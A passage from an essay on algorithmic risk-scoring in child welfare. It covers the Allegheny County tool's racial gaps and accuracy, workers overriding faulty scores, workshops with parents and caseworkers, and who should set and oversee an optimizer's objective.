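| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

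The main finding held, since the workers' gap was still about 11 points smaller than the tool's. But in the new data the gap was almost the same before and after the tool was introduced, so there is little evidence that the tool narrowed it.

The size of the difference also depends on the cut-off. The researchers chose 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did. In the new data, however, relying on the tool alone would lead to investigations of about 59% of the Black and white children, while the workers investigated about 47%. A stricter policy would be a fairer comparison. If the county investigated only the children whom the tool flagged as mandatory, about 27% of the total, the gap would be 11.7 points. This is still wider than the workers' gap, so the finding doesn't rest on the choice of 15, but it is wider by only about 5 points instead of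 about 11.

The accuracy result reversed between the two analyses. In the first, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and the researchers no longer say which is better. They counted an investigation as right if the child went into care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Workers weren't trying to predict either event, and investigating a family changes the chance of both.

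A gap in investigation rates doesn't prove unfairness either, because children in one group may be in danger more often. Better evidence for the workers' judgment comes from a technical fault that gave some reports the wrong score until December 2017. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the workers' decisions while the fault lasted. Kawakami and colleagues report the study's main finding, that workers reliably noticed and overrode the faulty scores.

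Algorithms can also correct workers. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In Allegheny County, workers seem mostly to have corrected the algorithm. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that call screeners are now reducing the bias of a tool the county introduced to reduce theirs.

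### What parents and workers wanted

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 publications on algorithms in American child welfare in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* and found that most left out caseworkers' perspectives, such as those in their case notes. In 28, the algorithm predicted the risk of future maltreatment. Only two used facts about the agency as predictors, and only one used facts about the caseworker.

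For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops and asked 35 people, mostly from New York and California, whether agencies should use predictive models at all. At least 14 were parents whom an agency had investigated or otherwise affected, and 20 had worked or trained in child social work. Some belonged to both groups.

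Of the 32 survey respondents, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. In the discussions, most participants opposed the models. Parents said the system punishes families when they need help, and that a risk score would add surveillance and give them one more thing to fight. Workers worried that agencies would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child then died.

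The two groups agreed more than the researchers had expected, but they stressed different changes. Parents wanted a say in laws and policies, and money for basics such as housing. They wanted any model to include what a family does to keep a child safe and to leave out the family's postcode. Some wanted data that would help them challenge an agency's claims about them. Workers and administrators asked for smaller caseloads, better supervision and decisions by teams. Two of them suggested software for teachers and others who must by law report suspicions. It would advise them when a family needs a service instead of a report.

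Some participants would have accepted a model that offered families childcare or housing. Others feared that any link to the agency would discourage people from asking for help. Views on abolishing the child-welfare system didn't divide by group. In one workshop, all four participants were workers who favoured abolition, but two would have kept the predictive tools. One parent wanted a reformed system without the models.

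The researchers recruited partly through an organization for affected parents, which probably attracted critics, and only a few participants had been in foster care as children. So the survey doesn't show how common these views are, but it does show how much people's answers depend on what they are asked. An earlier project that worked with an agency asked people about particular design choices, and its researchers recommended more transparency and better communication. Most participants in this survey rejected the models when given the chance.

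### Discretion as policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that public policy is partly made by the people who deliver it. Teachers, police officers and social workers have vague goals, too many cases and too little time, and nobody can watch most of their decisions. They have to use discretion and develop routines to get through the work. Legislators may promise to protect every child in danger, but in practice the policy is whatever call screeners do with the reports they get. Lipsky thought this could be harmful, because workers under pressure may ration their attention or favour the clients most likely to make them look successful.

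His account supports letting frontline workers set objectives. They know the cases, and if they already make policy, typing an instruction makes that policy visible. The Allegheny tool offers some direct evidence. Workers complained that separated parents report each other out of spite, which makes repeated reports a poor sign of danger. The designers dropped repeated reports as a target for much the same reason. If call screeners had helped choose the target, the county might have avoided two years of scores based on it.

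But most of the workers' successes came from knowing facts about particular cases, such as that a father was in jail or a boy was in custody. An optimizer can use such knowledge only if someone turns it into a general rule and the data contain the necessary facts. The evidence that workers are good at overriding scores is therefore weaker evidence that they would be good at writing objectives. For example, the specialists who designed bad rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent still judged single situations sensibly.

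The main argument against letting call screeners set the objective is that one screener's error could affect every case. Suppose an office has 20 screeners with equal caseloads, and each one's personal leanings typically make her investigation rate 10 percentage points too high or too low. If these errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the office's overall rate is typically off by 10/√20, or about 2 points. If one screener's instruction governs every case, the office's rate is typically off by the full 10 points, and there are no colleagues with different results to reveal the mistake.

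This argument has limits. Errors cancel only in the total, so with 20 screeners, what happens to a family still depends on who answers the phone, while a single rule treats similar families alike. One call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that decisions had become more consistent since the tool arrived. Prejudices that all 20 share don't cancel at all. The problem of scale applies equally to researchers and managers, whose objectives also reach everyone, so it is a reason not to let any one person set the objective, rather than a reason to exclude frontline workers.

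The other worry is that an instruction may serve the agency or the worker. Kawakami and colleagues saw a supervisor decline to investigate a report with a middling score, partly to spare overworked caseworkers. In the workshops, some participants said workers often manipulate simpler risk checklists to get the result they want. The supervisor's choice affected one family and may have helped it. But if she typed "send fewer borderline cases", an optimizer would apply her concern about workload to every family in the county, and the instruction would look like an ordinary priority.

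On balance, the evidence supports giving frontline workers a say in choosing the objective and letting them override its results. Overrides matter whoever writes the objective, as the faulty scores showed. In Allegheny County, at least two people considered each report, and they often asked colleagues for advice. An objective that covers thousands of cases should get at least as much discussion as a single report.

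### Holding the specifier to account

The simplest safeguard is to record each instruction, who gave it, the formula the software made from it, and how that formula changed who gets what. Recording the words alone isn't enough, because the same instruction can fit more than one formula. Allegheny County wrongly requires supervisors to explain a decision to depart from a very high score but not a decision to follow it. Records can also intimidate people, as the monthly meetings about overrides did, so someone other than the tool's defenders should review them.

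Limits on the use of protected traits, such as race, religion or disability, are hard to enforce because other facts can serve as proxies for them. Most child-welfare models already leave race out, and software can refuse an instruction that mentions it. But many workers in Allegheny County thought the tool scored families too high when they had a long history with public services, and Black families have more such history on average. An instruction to "prioritize families with a long service record" would pass any filter for forbidden words. The agency must therefore also compare results across groups, which requires recording race even if the optimizer can't use it.

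Appeals give beneficiaries a way to object. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit team's criticism that some of the Allegheny predictors "offer no means of recourse for families". A parent can't undo an old jail record, and a MacArthur Foundation summary of the audit lists among its findings that there is no way to amend past data. People also need to know there is something to appeal. The caseworker who visits an Allegheny family doesn't see the score, so she can't explain what part it played.

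If Asha gets a health worker's call on appeal, another woman loses hers. The appeal does the most good if it leads the programme to examine the instruction that left Asha out, because other women who didn't complain will have lost their calls for the same reason.

An accountable body can approve or reject an objective before it affects anyone. Stapleton and colleagues point to a model law under which elected representatives must approve a government's surveillance technology, including predictive models. Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review and independent evaluations, which is more than many agencies do, but reviewers hired by an agency don't answer to the families it investigates. Elected representatives may not protect these families well either, because they are a small and often unpopular group. That is a reason to give parents seats on the body that approves the objective.

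A council couldn't approve every instruction from a health worker who changes her priorities each week. It could set limits in advance, such as how far an instruction may reduce any group's share of the calls, and review only the instructions that exceed them. Investigations of families need much tighter limits than phone calls to mothers, because a family can ignore a call but can't easily refuse an investigation.
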